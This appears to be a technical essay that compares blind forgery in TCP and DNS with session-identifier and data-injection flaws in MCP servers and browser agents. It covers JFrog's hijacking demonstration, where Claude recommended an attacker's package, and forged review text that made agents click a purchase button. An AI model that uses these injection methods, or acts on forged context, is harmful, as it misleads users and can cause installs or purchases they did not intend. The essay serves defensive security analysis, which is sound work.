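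Under the old rules, a forged SYN could also reset an open connection, because a receiver that got a SYN inside its window treated it as a sign that the other machine had restarted. Under the new rule, the receiver answers any SYN on an open connection with a challenge, whatever its sequence number, and keeps the connection open. If the other machine has in fact restarted, it will reply with a reset and can then connect again.

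For data, the receiver can't insist on one exact sequence number, because packets often arrive out of order. Ramaiah and colleagues instead tightened the check on the acknowledgement number, the field that reports which bytes the sender has received. Call the acknowledgement number *a*, the oldest byte still awaiting acknowledgement *u*, and the next byte to be sent *t*. The old rule accepted

$$u - (2^{31} - 1) \le a \le t,$$

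which is about half of all possible numbers. An attacker needed at most two acknowledgement guesses for every sequence guess, so the check added only one bit and the mean number of tries was 2^32/*w*. The new rule accepts

$$u - W \le a \le t,$$

where *W* is the largest window the other side has ever offered. This leaves room for packets that arrive a little late with old acknowledgements. If *W* is 65,535 and little data is awaiting acknowledgement, the check now contributes about 16 bits. Together with the 16 from the sequence number, that makes about 32, up from 17.

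Even so, the standard only permits the data check, while it recommends the checks on resets and SYNs. Ramaiah and colleagues explain that data injection seemed twice as hard as the other attacks. Doubling the difficulty adds only one effective bit, which hardly justifies the weaker recommendation when forged data can do more harm than a closed connection. However, the attacker has limited control over the result. Injected bytes usually fall beyond the next byte the receiver expects, so the receiver holds them until the genuine sender fills the gap. The data may then be corrupted, or the two machines may keep sending each other contradictory acknowledgements until one drops the connection.

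Challenges create some work for the receiver, so Ramaiah and colleagues suggested a limit, for example 10 challenges in any 5 seconds. They knew of no attack that exploited the lack of a limit and recommended it as a precaution, but the limit later gave outsiders a way to discover the sequence number. The other changes also have drawbacks. Some firewalls delete their record of a connection as soon as a reset passes through and then drop the challenge, which leaves the connection open at one end. Both machines also need the changes, because an attacker can send forged packets to either.

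These checks are still needed when a higher-level protocol encrypts the traffic. Protocols that run on top of TCP, such as TLS for web traffic, can reject forged data, but TCP handles a reset before they are involved. CISA therefore recommended IPsec or the MD5 option, which adds a keyed signature to each TCP packet. OpenBSD's routing software did not use window scaling unless one of these was in place.

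### How Kaminsky made DNS guesses cheap to repeat

A DNS resolver looks up names for many users and caches the answers, so a forged answer can misdirect everyone who uses that resolver. The forgery has to reach the resolver before the genuine reply and carry the right 16-bit query identifier. Ben-Simhon and Klein (2026) recount in *DNS Cache Poisoning Like it's 2006* that until 2008 most resolvers depended almost entirely on those 16 bits. The designers assumed that an attacker who failed would have to wait a long time before trying again, because the resolver would cache the genuine answer and stop sending queries.

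In 2008 Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker could keep trying while the genuine answer was still in the cache. A DNS reply can include additional records, such as the name of the server responsible for a domain, so the attacker could forge replies to other queries and put the false information in those records. This removed the limit on *k* without shortening the identifier.

If 100 forged replies, each with a different identifier, arrive before the genuine one in each round, a round succeeds with probability 100/65,536, or about 0.15%, and the attacker reaches a 50% chance of success after 454 rounds. That takes less than 8 minutes at one round a second, but would take about 15 months if a cached answer blocked further attempts for a day after each round.

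DNS developers responded by adding bits that an attacker had to guess. A reply must go to the port from which the resolver sent its query, and many resolvers had been using a fixed or predictable port. In 1995, Paul Vixie had suggested randomising both the port and the identifier, though he warned that this might not be enough. The IETF's January 2009 rules on identifiers also required random ports. In *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, Hubert and van Mook (2009) expected the measures to make forgery "many orders of magnitude harder". Random ports add 14 to 16 bits to the identifier's 16, for a total of 30 to 32. In the example above, an attacker would then need 86 to 345 days of uninterrupted attack for an even chance of success.

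The bits add up only if the attacker has to guess the port and the identifier together. An attacker who can find the port separately needs at most 65,536 tries for the port and another 65,536 for the identifier, instead of 4.3 billion for the pair. *POPS* (Afek, Berger and Bremler-Barr, 2025) describes later attacks that did this, for example by predicting the port that a home or office router assigned. An attacker can also shrink the set of possible ports. According to *Cross User/App Network Attacks* (2026), earlier researchers did so by using up most of the ports on the target machine, leaving the resolver few to choose from.

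### The BIND flaw of October 2025

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker cannot calculate the values. In BIND 9, the most widely used open-source resolver, that assumption failed again in 2025. BIND took both the identifier and the port from a fast generator with 128 bits of internal state. Each new state was a linear function of the previous one, so every output the attacker observed gave equations about the state. With enough equations, the attacker could solve for the whole state and calculate later values.

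BIND also used the same generator to shuffle the order of addresses in each reply when a name had several, which spread traffic among the servers. Anyone allowed to query the resolver could see the order and, in the current versions, learn enough about the generator from it to predict the next identifier and port. Bellovin had warned in 1989 that one output of a weak generator might give away the next, and in BIND this happened even though the two outputs served different purposes.

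Ben-Simhon and Klein ran 14 baseline tests of 100 attempts each on their own servers and succeeded 92% to 100% of the time. They usually needed no more than four forged replies, so a check with a nominal 30 to 32 bits effectively had about 2. Heavy traffic made prediction harder, because other queries also advanced the generator. At 10,000 queries a second, their best method still worked more than 94% of the time, but the one for the oldest supported version failed completely.

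They also tested public resolvers by comparing their predictions with the queries that arrived at their own server, without sending forged replies. They could predict both values for three of the four resolvers that responded reliably. The fourth appeared to be behind a router that rewrote its ports. Four resolvers are too few to estimate how many were vulnerable in practice, and large providers may use different settings.

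DNS cookies, another random value that a server returns with its replies, added little protection. In the test, BIND rejected forged replies for 60 seconds, then stopped requiring the cookie and began to accept them. The attacker only had to wait, even though the cookie was still hard to guess.

The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which maintains BIND, learned of the flaw on 19 August 2025 and released fixes on 22 October. ISC's *CVE-2025-40780* (2025) rates the severity at 8.6 out of 10, lists upgrading as the only remedy, and reports no known attacks. In *Use cryptographically-secure pseudo-random generator everywhere*, Surý (2025) replaced the old generator with the operating system's cryptographically secure one, whose state an observer cannot work out from its outputs. ISC also removed the random ordering of addresses from BIND's development version.

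## Side channels that let an outsider infer the secret number

BIND's new generator made its values unpredictable again, but an attacker does not have to predict a value if the target's behaviour shows which guesses are right. Such behaviour is a side channel, an observable by-product that reveals what the designers wanted to hide. The best-known example in TCP came from the limit on challenge acknowledgements that RFC 5961, the 2010 standard against blind attacks, recommended as a precaution. *Off-Path TCP Exploits* (Cao, Qian and colleagues, 2016) showed that the limit in Linux let outsiders find out whether their forged packets had matched (CVE-2016-5696).

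### One counter for every connection

Linux adopted the whole standard in version 3.6, in September 2012, and allowed 100 challenges a second across the entire machine. If a forged packet triggered a challenge on someone else's connection, the challenge went to that connection's real owner but still used up one of the 100. An attacker with an ordinary connection to the same machine could then find out how many challenges were left. If 99 were left instead of 100, the forged packet had probably matched.

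The standard has three triggers for a challenge. One revealed whether two machines had a connection and which ports it used, another revealed whether a guessed sequence number lay inside the acceptance window, and the third revealed the acknowledgement number. The attacker could therefore confirm each value before starting on the next. *Investigation of the 2016 Linux TCP Stack Vulnerability at Scale* (Quach, Wang and Qian) calls this "divide and conquer".

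As with DNS ports and identifiers, two separate searches are far shorter than a joint one. Linux chose ports from a default range of about 28,000, and a window of 12,600 bytes divides the sequence numbers into about 341,000 blocks. An attacker who must get both right in the same packet faces

$$28{,}000 \times 341{,}000 \approx 9.5\ \text{billion}$$

combinations. One who can test them separately needs at most

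$$28{,}000 + 341{,}000 = 369{,}000$$

tries. At 5,000 packets a second, the rate in most of the experiments, the first search takes up to 22 days and the second up to 74 seconds. In effective bits, the protection fell from about 33 to 18.5.

The counter also defeated the purpose of requiring a reset to match the expected sequence number exactly. An inexact number triggered a challenge only if it fell inside the window, so an attacker could find the window first and then search it for the exact number.

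Cao and colleagues report that their attacks took 40 to 60 seconds on average and succeeded 88% to 97% of the time. They had the most success closing remote-login connections to eight cloud servers around the world, which worked in 97% of attempts. They also tested connections between their own relay and 40 others in Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The attack failed against 16 of them, probably because firewalls dropped the forged packets. On connections to five relays that were carrying traffic, the success rate fell to 77%, because the window moves as data flows. They also inserted a fake registration form into a news site's unencrypted page, as displayed in their own browser, in 7 of 10 attempts.

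A similar attack from 2007 used a packet counter in Windows, but it took close to 20 minutes and seldom worked. Windows and FreeBSD were not vulnerable to the new attack in 2016 because neither had fully implemented the 2010 standard.

### The repairs and how fast they spread

Linux 4.0, released in April 2015, had already added a per-connection limit. It was meant to stop two machines that had fallen out of sync from exchanging acknowledgements forever. It did not separate the attacker's connection from the victim's, because it exempted packets that carried data, and the challenges it did cover still counted towards the shared total.

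Cao's group reported the flaw on 5 July 2016. Three days later, in *tcp: make challenge acks less predictable*, the Google engineer Dumazet (2016) proposed raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 and making it less regular. The version that Linux adopted picks a new random limit between 500 and 1,500 every second, which hides a single missing challenge. The limit has a standard deviation of about 289, so an attacker would need to average roughly 289², or 83,000, readings to reduce the error to the size of that one-challenge difference. At one reading a second, that would take nearly a day for each question.

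Random variation makes the counter slow to read, but connections still share it. Cao and colleagues preferred to replace it with a separate counter for each connection. A second patch, on 14 July, moved towards this by limiting each connection to one challenge per half second, whatever the packet carried. Linux 4.7 included the fix but kept the shared limit. In August 2022 Dumazet turned that limit off by default and warned in the documentation that it "probably should not be enabled".

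Quach and colleagues scanned popular websites for almost six months, starting on 19 August 2016, nine days after the flaw became widely known. They estimate that about half of the top million sites had been vulnerable. In the first scan, 41% of the addresses behind the top 10,000 sites were patched and 26% were still vulnerable. Most of the rest ran systems that had never had the flaw. For the top 100 sites, the figures were 19% and 33%. Among servers that needed the patch, about 61% had it in the top 10,000, but only 37% in the top 100.

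The largest sites were probably slower because they run their own customised systems and have to restart machines to replace the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google's servers stayed vulnerable until late October, although a Google engineer had written the first patch. The top 100 sites caught up by mid-November. Among companies that deliver other sites' content, Cloudflare and Akamai had no vulnerable servers on the first day, while Amazon's CloudFront had patched none after six months. Some of the delay came from the groups that distribute Linux. Fedora, a version of Linux, released its fix nine days after the first patch, but Debian, the slowest major version, took more than six weeks longer.

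### Other things that connections share

Later attacks exploited other ways in which a stranger's traffic affected the attacker's own. One involved the Internet Protocol's packet identification number. Linux kept a private counter for each TCP connection but used a pool of 2,048 shared counters for most other packets. Feng, Fu and colleagues (2020) discovered in *Off-Path TCP Exploits of the Mixed IPID Assignment* that a forged error message could move a TCP connection onto the shared pool. An attacker whose own packets used the same counter could then detect the challenges that a server sent to the victim, without relying on the 2016 limit. The attack took up to 215 seconds on average and worked more than 88% of the time, and over 20% of the 100,000 most popular websites were vulnerable. In 2022 Linux stopped using the shared counters for established connections.

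Sharing an Internet address creates a similar problem. Home routers, mobile networks and virtual private networks (VPNs) commonly put many devices behind one address. A server stores a single value for all the devices at an address, which is the size of the largest packet the route there can carry. It lowers this value when it receives a report that a packet was too big, if the report quotes a plausible sequence number. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Path TCP Exploits*, showed that a forged report with a correct guess also shrinks the packets sent to every other device at the address, including one the attacker controls. Their attack took 220 seconds on average and succeeded 70% of the time.

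The researchers tested 50 real networks and found 38 vulnerable. The other 12 assigned ports at random, which kept the attacker from finding the victim's connection. Cisco introduced random ports in some of its firmware. Random ports hide the connection but do not stop the server from leaking, so the researchers also asked the IETF to have servers store a separate packet size for each connection.

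VPN servers also keep all their customers' connections in one table. Many let a customer keep their original port number unless another customer is using it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Adversaries* that an attacker who subscribes to the same service can use this to discover other customers' ports. Forged resets could also make the server drop a victim's entry, because several kinds of server software checked the sequence number loosely or not at all. Eight of nine commercial providers were vulnerable to at least one attack. The ninth, ProtonVPN, used random ports and strict reset checks.

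FreeBSD made its checks strict. The maintainers of Linux's Netfilter, which does the same job, were reluctant. They pointed out that a machine in the middle cannot always know the state of the two ends, so strict checks might leave dead entries in the table until it filled up. They suggested using firewall rules while discussions continued. Their objection is reasonable but applies only to the reset checks. Random ports would close the other leak without affecting how the server clears old entries.

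*Cross User/App Network Attacks* considers a remote attacker working with an unprivileged malicious app on the same device as the victim app. The keyed formula for initial sequence numbers does not include the user, so two apps that connect to the same server from the same port get the same offset from the clock. Operating systems normally hide the sequence number from apps, but a packet-filtering feature in Linux and an old routing option in several systems exposed it. The malicious app could use its own number to narrow the victim's to between 1,000 and 12,000 candidates, or 10 to 13.5 effective bits.

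In tests, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts, depending on the system. Linux closed both leaks in 2026. Apple was working on a fix in early September. Microsoft last said in August that it was still assessing the report. The paper also proposes adding the user's identity to the formula, so that one user's numbers no longer help to predict another's.

A side channel can survive encryption, because encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. *Off-Path TCP Hijacking in Wi-Fi Networks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can infer the state of TCP connections from the sizes of encrypted Wi-Fi transmissions. Padding messages to a common length would hide their original lengths but add traffic.

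### Rules for rejections, limits and secrets

These cases support three design rules. The first is that an outsider should not be able to distinguish one rejection from another. In the 2016 attack, the challenge went only to the real owner of the address, but an outsider could still learn from its effect on the counter. The rule must therefore cover everything an outsider can observe, including delays, packet sizes and remaining allowances.

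A system's response to wrong guesses can also help or hinder the attacker. The Windows DNS client abandons a query after receiving five replies with wrong identifiers. In the tests in *Cross User/App Network Attacks*, this helped the attacker, who could start the next attempt after about 7 milliseconds instead of 55. Apple's client switches to TCP for about 10 seconds after a single wrong reply, and the attack fails because forging a TCP reply takes far more than guessing an identifier.

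Limits should also be separate for each party. With separate limits, the total number of challenges can grow with the number of connections, although Cao and colleagues knew of no evidence that this would cause trouble in practice. *Cross User/App Network Attacks* recommends setting limits per user rather than per process, since a malicious program can start as many processes as it likes.

The remaining rule is that software should test a secret as a whole. If an outsider can test a *b*-bit secret in *m* equal parts, the greatest number of guesses falls from $2^b$ to

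$$m \cdot 2^{b/m}.$$

If a server revealed whether each group of 8 bits in a 128-bit identifier was right, an attacker could find the identifier in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Response time can reveal this. A program that compares two values from left to right and stops at the first difference takes slightly longer when more of the guess is correct, so careful programmers use comparisons that always take the same time.

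### What the rules ask of an agent system

All of this evidence comes from network software, so applying it to agents is an inference. The conditions are similar, though. A server may pass messages to many agents on behalf of customers who do not trust each other, and an agent may reply in public to people whose comments it reads.

If a server recognises clients by session identifiers, it should return the same error after about the same delay whether an identifier never existed, has expired or belongs to another client. The error only has to tell an honest client to open a new session. The server can record the exact reason in a log that clients cannot read, so that the operator can still diagnose faults. It should also check the identifier and the client's right to use it in one step, and return a single result.

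Each customer should have a separate allowance for requests, failed attempts and queue space, so that one customer's activity doesn't change how much another has left. An operator may still want an overall cap to protect the server from overload. Setting that cap far above normal use would make it harder to exploit. Administrators did much the same to protect Linux in 2016, raising the shared limit to a very large number until they could install the patch. But a cap that one customer can reach remains a possible side channel.

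When an agent rejects a comment that failed a provenance check, its public reply should not say which part failed, because the commenter can read it. This is harder to guarantee for a model than for a server, since a model composes its own replies and may repeat parts of its context, including the separators around untrusted text. If the software around the model makes the rejection itself, sending a fixed message would avoid the problem.

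## Predictable session identifiers in the Model Context Protocol

The closest published parallel to TCP sequence prediction in agent software is CVE-2025-6515, a flaw in oatpp-mcp, a library that adds MCP support to the open-source C++ web framework Oat++. The software security company JFrog disclosed the flaw in October 2025. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains how an outsider could learn session identifiers before the server assigned them to other people, then use one to insert a tool result of their choice into someone else's agent context.

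### How a reply finds its client

A web server normally answers each request on the connection that carried it. In a server-sent event (SSE) stream, the server leaves that answer unfinished so it can keep adding messages while the connection stays open. The stream runs only from server to client, so the client has to send its own messages as separate web requests.

In MCP's original web transport, the client opened a stream, and the server's first message on it gave the client an address for all later requests. That address contained a session identifier. When a tool call arrived there, the server ran the tool and sent the result on the stream with the same identifier. The client could therefore open a new connection for every request and still receive the results on the original stream.

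The server therefore sent the result to whoever had opened the stream, even if someone else had sent the request. An outsider who posted a request under another client's identifier would make the server run a tool and deliver the result to that client. The attack was blind because the outsider would not see the result.

### Why the identifiers came round again

In oatpp-mcp, each session's identifier was the memory address of its record on the server. Two open sessions cannot occupy the same memory, so they never shared an identifier. But when a session closes, the program frees its memory, and the allocator (the code that assigns memory) often gives the same address to a later session. JFrog points out that an attacker could open and close many sessions, note their identifiers and wait for the server to assign one of them to a legitimate client.

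If an attacker has recorded 1,000 addresses and a new client receives one of them, the attacker needs at most 1,000 tries to find it, so a number that looks 64 bits long has only about 10 effective bits. Morris's attack on 4.2BSD required the attacker to add 64 to an observed number, whereas here a list of old values was enough. Solaris had a similar weakness when a temporary Internet address passed to a new user. Both here and in Solaris, the attacker had to wait for the system to reassign an address and could not easily choose who received it.

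Reusing identifiers would be a fault even without an attacker, because a delayed request from a closed session could reach a newer session with the same identifier, much as a stale packet could reach a new TCP connection. JFrog also notes that the identifiers revealed memory addresses inside the server, which it considers a separate risk.

### Matching replies to requests

A planted result also had to pass a check by the client. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling functions on another machine. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, every request carries an ID, either a string or a whole number, and the response must repeat it. The sender must not reuse an ID within a session. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) has the same rules for requests. Neither version requires request IDs to be hard to guess, so a client that simply counts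 upwards complies.

According to JFrog, most clients count upwards and accept only messages with a number they expect. An attacker could therefore try low numbers until one matched. JFrog calls these numbers event IDs, but in MCP, event IDs let a client resume a broken stream. JFrog probably means request IDs, because the sender chooses those and the server copies them into its reply.

If a client has sent no more than 32 requests since it connected, the request awaiting a reply has one of 32 numbers, so the check adds at most 5 effective bits. It adds fewer if several requests are waiting, because matching any of them is enough. The attacker cannot see when a request is waiting, so a correct number may still arrive too early or too late, but the attacker can try again by sending another message.

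JFrog advises clients to use unpredictable IDs instead and to reject any message whose ID or type they did not expect. The specification already allows string IDs, so a client could put 128 random bits in each one without any change to the server. Random IDs would not protect notifications, which are one-way messages that report events such as a change in the list of available tools, because MCP forbids notifications to carry an ID.

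### JFrog's demonstration with Claude

JFrog tested the attack on its own server, which returned the names of Python packages. It connected a client running Anthropic's Claude, and the user asked for an image-processing package. Meanwhile, the attacker sent the server many requests for a different package under previously used session identifiers. Claude recommended the attacker's package and dropped the reply to the user's request.

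In a real attack, a developer who followed the recommendation could install malicious software. Claude had little chance of detecting the problem, because the answer came from the server the user had chosen, on the right stream and with an acceptable number, and it named a package, as the user had asked. Claude would have needed independent information that the package was a bad choice.

The demonstration shows that the attack can work against a real client. JFrog gives no success rate and does not say how many messages the attack took or how long the attacker waited for an identifier to recur. The attacker was limited to what the server's tools could return. An attacker using a server that only reported the weather could deliver a forecast for the wrong city but could not recommend a package.

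The attack works only if the application uses oatpp-mcp's event-stream transport and the attacker can reach the server over the network. The library can also exchange messages directly between two programs on the same machine, and that mode is not vulnerable.

The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025), rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. The attacker needs no account on the server, but the score is lowered because the attack is complex and requires the victim to do something. The record rates the effect on integrity as high and the effect on confidentiality as none, which fits an attacker who can plant messages but not read them. When CISA assessed the flaw on 20 October 2025, it recorded no exploitation. JFrog's advisory of the same day, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), credits Ori Hollander with the discovery, lists all versions as affected and offers no mitigation.

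### How far the comparison with TCP goes

Both systems first identify a connection and then check whether a message fits into it.

| | TCP | MCP over an event stream |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the connection | Two addresses and two ports | Session identifier |
| What a message must match | Sequence number within the acceptance window | ID of a request awaiting a reply |
| Where the checks take place | Both at the receiving machine | Session identifier at the server, request ID at the client |
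| What the attacker sends | A packet with a false source address | An ordinary request under someone else's identifier |
| Who produces the planted data | The attacker | The genuine server, at the attacker's request |

The session identifier corresponds to TCP's addresses and ports. An attacker often knows a TCP connection's addresses and at least one of its ports, and the sequence number provides most of the protection. In the MCP attack, the request ID provided almost no protection, so security depended almost entirely on the session identifier. Although it was meant for routing messages, it had become the main secret, as TCP's initial sequence number had in 1985.

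The request ID works more like the identifier in a DNS query than like a TCP sequence number. It does not put data in order, and there is no gap for the genuine sender to fill. A client that accepts the first reply with the right ID will ignore later ones, so the attacker's matching reply has to arrive before the genuine one. In JFrog's test, the user's real answer arrived after the attacker's.

A TCP receiver can check the ports and the sequence number together. In MCP, the two checks happen on different machines, and an attacker may be able to pass them one at a time. The Model Context Protocol transport rules require a server using Streamable HTTP, the web transport that replaced the original one in March 2025, to return a "not found" error for a session it has ended. An honest client needs this error to know that it must start a new session, but an outsider could use it to distinguish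 live identifiers from dead ones. This does little harm if identifiers are long and random, because the attacker can test only complete identifiers.

Some network defences also do not work here. Morris wanted gateways to reject packets with forged internal addresses, but the MCP attacker connects from a real address. Encryption does not help because the attacker has their own encrypted connection. If the server signed each tool result, the injected result would have a valid signature too, because the server did produce it. The signature would have to cover the requester's identity, and the client would have to check it.

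### What MCP required of session identifiers

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) says that session identifiers in the newer transport "should" be unique and cryptographically secure. JFrog describes these properties as required, but in technical standards "should" is a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. The revision also lets servers assign no identifiers at all. For the older transport, which oatpp-mcp used, JFrog found no explicit requirement even for uniqueness. Gont and Arce blamed similar gaps in specifications for many of the predictable numbers in Internet protocols.

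The security guidance that accompanied the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision was stricter. It required secure, non-deterministic session identifiers and recommended generating them with a secure random number generator. It also suggested replacing or expiring identifiers, which limits how long a stolen or guessed one stays useful. JFrog recommends at least 128 bits of randomness, enough to defeat a year of guessing at a million tries a second.

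The guidance also forbade servers to use sessions for authentication. A server that required users to log in had to verify every request, regardless of its session identifier. The guidance recommended storing session data under both the session identifier and the user's identity, taken from a verified access token (the credential a login system issues). An attacker who guessed the session identifier would then look up a different record, because the attacker's token belongs to a different user.

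Binding a session to a user's verified identity protects the session even after its identifier leaks, which randomness cannot do. But binding requires users to log in, so a server that allows anonymous use must rely mainly on unpredictable identifiers.

The same guidance described how an attacker who hijacked a session could still plant text under Streamable HTTP. That transport normally returns a reply on the connection that carried the request, so the reply to an attacker's request would go back to the attacker. But some servers let a client resume an interrupted reply on a new stream, so if the attacker sent a request and cut it off, the reply could reach the victim. An attacker might also use a tool that changed which tools the server offered. The server's notification of the change could then lead the victim's client to load tools its user did not know about. The risk was greatest when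 several copies of a server shared one message queue and sorted messages only by session identifier.

### Random identifiers without an ownership check

In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) reported that MCP's official Python development kit had not followed the rule on binding. The kit sent each request to the session named in the request without checking that the authenticated sender had created that session. The flaw scored 7.1, higher than the one in oatpp-mcp, even though the identifiers were random. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60667 · Pypi · Mcp*, an attacker would first have had to obtain an identifier, such as from a log or by watching network traffic.

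The corrected version records who created each session. If someone else presents the identifier, the server returns the same "not found" error as for an identifier that never existed, so the reply does not confirm that the session exists. When many people connect through one shared application, the server may receive only the application's identity. The operator must then also supply each user's identity to keep their sessions separate.

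The official Ruby SDK had two related flaws. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) describes one that let an attacker with a valid session identifier take over the victim's event stream and read what the server sent, so the attacker was no longer blind. GitLab's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026) describes the other, which let an attacker with a stolen identifier run tools in the victim's session without the victim easily noticing.

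Ramu (2026), a security engineer, argues in the abstract of a November conference talk that MCP session identifiers work much like bearer tokens, which give access to anyone who holds them. According to Ramu, most of the development kits make only basic checks and leave the important decisions to developers without clear guidance. The flaws in the Python and Ruby kits support this view. The protocol's guidance had recommended binding sessions to users since at least November 2025, but its own kits did not do so reliably until the following year.

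### The removal of sessions in 2026

The July 2026 revision removed the session identifier and the opening exchange in which the server assigned it. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team justified the change mainly by the needs of large services. Operators previously had to keep sending a client to the same copy of a server or give all the copies a shared store of session data, but now any copy can answer any request.

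The change also removed the mechanism that JFrog had exploited. The server now sends each reply in the response to the request that caused it, and an attacker's request has no session identifier to direct the reply elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also lists the removal of stream resumption, so a client that loses its connection must resend the request under a new ID. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is processing a request from that user's client.

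Many services still need to remember things between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket. In the new revision, the server creates a handle, an identifier that the model receives in a tool result and passes back in later calls. The Model Context Protocol team (2026) prefers this to hidden session data because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools.

An attacker who guesses or steals a handle might read or change another user's data. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends random handles bound to the user. The previous guidance was stricter in one respect, because it required session identifiers to be unpredictable. The weaker wording is hard to justify, since handles are probably more exposed than session identifiers were. A session identifier travelled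 in a part of the message that the model did not need to see, but a handle sits in the agent's context, where the model might copy it into a public reply or pass it to the wrong tool. Binding the handle to the user would limit the damage from such a leak.

A separate flaw in the official TypeScript kit shows that servers without sessions can still mix up their clients. According to GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), some servers used a single connection-handling object for several clients, and that object used only the request ID to decide where to send a reply. The kit's clients all numbered their requests from 0, so two clients would often use the same ID at the same time. The later request then replaced the earlier one in the object's records, and the earlier client's reply could go to the wrong client.

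This could happen by accident, without an attacker. The fix, released in February 2026, made the software stop with an error when a developer reused the object, rather than making the IDs random. That is the better repair for this fault, because the ID only has to be unique within one client's requests and should never have been used to tell clients apart.

Older servers will remain in use for some time. The July revision classifies the original event-stream transport as deprecated, which gives developers at least a year before its removal. Regardless of the latest specification, an operator who runs an older server needs random session identifiers and a check on who owns each session.

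### MCP Inspector, which had no secret to guess

Developers use MCP Inspector to test and debug MCP servers. It has a client, which the developer uses, and a proxy, which starts server programs on the developer's machine and passes messages to them. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate the client, so anyone who could get a request to the proxy could make it run commands, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), which credits Rémy Marot with reporting the flaw.

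The proxy accepted requests without any secret value, so it had zero effective bits of protection against forgery. An attacker did not need to observe earlier sessions or try several numbers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) classifies the flaw as missing authentication, whereas the record for oatpp-mcp lists insufficiently random values. The consequences were also worse, because the attacker could run programs directly without having to persuade a model to do anything. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives a severity of 9.4, which is not strictly comparable with the 6.8 for oatpp-mcp because it uses a newer version of the scoring system.

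Version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, made the proxy require a random session token, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*. A blind attacker can still send requests but now has to guess the token. Developers can turn the check off with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". This leaves even an updated proxy open to anyone who can reach it, so Wiz advises looking for the setting when investigating a possible attack.

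## Predictable and random identifiers inside the context

A server uses a session identifier to decide where to deliver a message, and the model never has to see that identifier. The context contains other identifiers, such as the number of a button on a web page, the sender of an email or the ID of a file. Software supplies them, but the model reads them as text and acts on them. An outsider who can put a convincing copy of one in a product review or an email may be able to redirect the agent. In the July 2026 study that introduced agent data injection, Choi and colleagues showed that several commercial agents had this weakness, and measured how much random identifiers reduced it.

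### How one record becomes two

Many tools return their results in JSON, a format that groups named fields inside braces and puts names and text in quotation marks. When the body of an email imitates a second message from someone else, the tool escapes the attacker's punctuation, so a JSON parser still reads one message with a strange body, but a model may read two. When the researchers tried this on ChatGPT and Claude with email tools connected, both attributed the message to the forged sender.

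Choi and colleagues express the effect as a formula. Let *I* be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text. The sign ∥ means that the attacker's text sits inside the data to its left. The attack succeeds when

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\ D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\ D_U)),$$

that is, when the model produces nearly the same output as if the attacker's text had come from the trusted source. The instructions are the same on both sides. The agent goes on doing what the user asked, but with false data, so a defence that looks for planted instructions has nothing to find. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer in which the agent follows the steps the user intended, but the attacker has supplied the account number.

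Choi and colleagues varied the punctuation in their attacks on GPT-5.2 to see how exact an imitation has to be. Escaped quotation marks, which a parser reads as ordinary text, worked 41.8% of the time. Curly quotation marks, which JSON does not recognise, worked 43.3% of the time, and even an unrelated symbol worked 38.8%. The completeness of the fake record mattered more than its punctuation. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks, while loose fields that did not form a valid record succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%.

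A model tolerates wrong marks because it estimates what a text most likely means, and text laid out like a record usually is one. This tolerance helps when an honest user supplies a badly formatted file, but it is also the equivalent of a wide acceptance window in TCP.

Escaping can still help if it changes how the marks look. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested Handlebars, a tool that many developers use to insert outside text into prompts. By default, Handlebars escapes angle brackets by replacing them with codes, a precaution designed for web pages, but leaves colons, square brackets and hash signs unchanged. Rashidi planted text that imitated the marks between turns of a conversation, to make it look like a new instruction from the developer or the user. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 12% for one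 style of mark built from angle brackets, but only from 94% to 75% for another. For a style built from a word and a colon, the rate was 100% with or without escaping. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attempt either way.

Those attacks forged instructions, so the rates don't apply to forged data. But they suggest why JSON's escaping did so little against Choi and colleagues' attacks. JSON puts a backslash before a quotation mark but leaves the mark visible, while the web-page method replaces the mark.

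### Buttons numbered in order

A browser agent needs a way to connect the model's decisions to a real page. The software in Choi and colleagues' study turns the page into a short text summary, in which each button, link and piece of visible text has a label. It also keeps a private map from each label to the actual element. When the model reads the summary and asks for a click on, say, element 7, the software looks up 7 in the map and clicks whatever is there.

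In the demonstration, a user asked for a summary of the customer reviews on a shopping page. One review contained text that looked like the page summary's entry for a button, which appeared to show more of the review. This fake entry carried the label of the shop's real purchase button. The model tried to click it to read more, and the software looked up the label and bought the product. The map from labels to page elements was correct throughout, and the attacker had only posted a review.

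The attack worked on Anthropic's browser extension Claude in Chrome, Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse the web, and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. All three numbered the elements in order. Antigravity also gave the model each element's position on the screen, but the researchers could forge that too. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click, but the message showed only the website, not the button or the reason for the click, so the user could not tell a purchase from a request to read more.

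An outsider can usually predict such a number by loading the page and counting, much as anyone in 1985 could learn a 4.2BSD machine's counter by opening an ordinary connection to it. The label then has close to zero effective bits. Variation between visitors' pages would add only a little uncertainty. If personal recommendations could move the button up to eight places in either direction, the attacker would have to guess among 17 numbers, which is about 4 bits of uncertainty.

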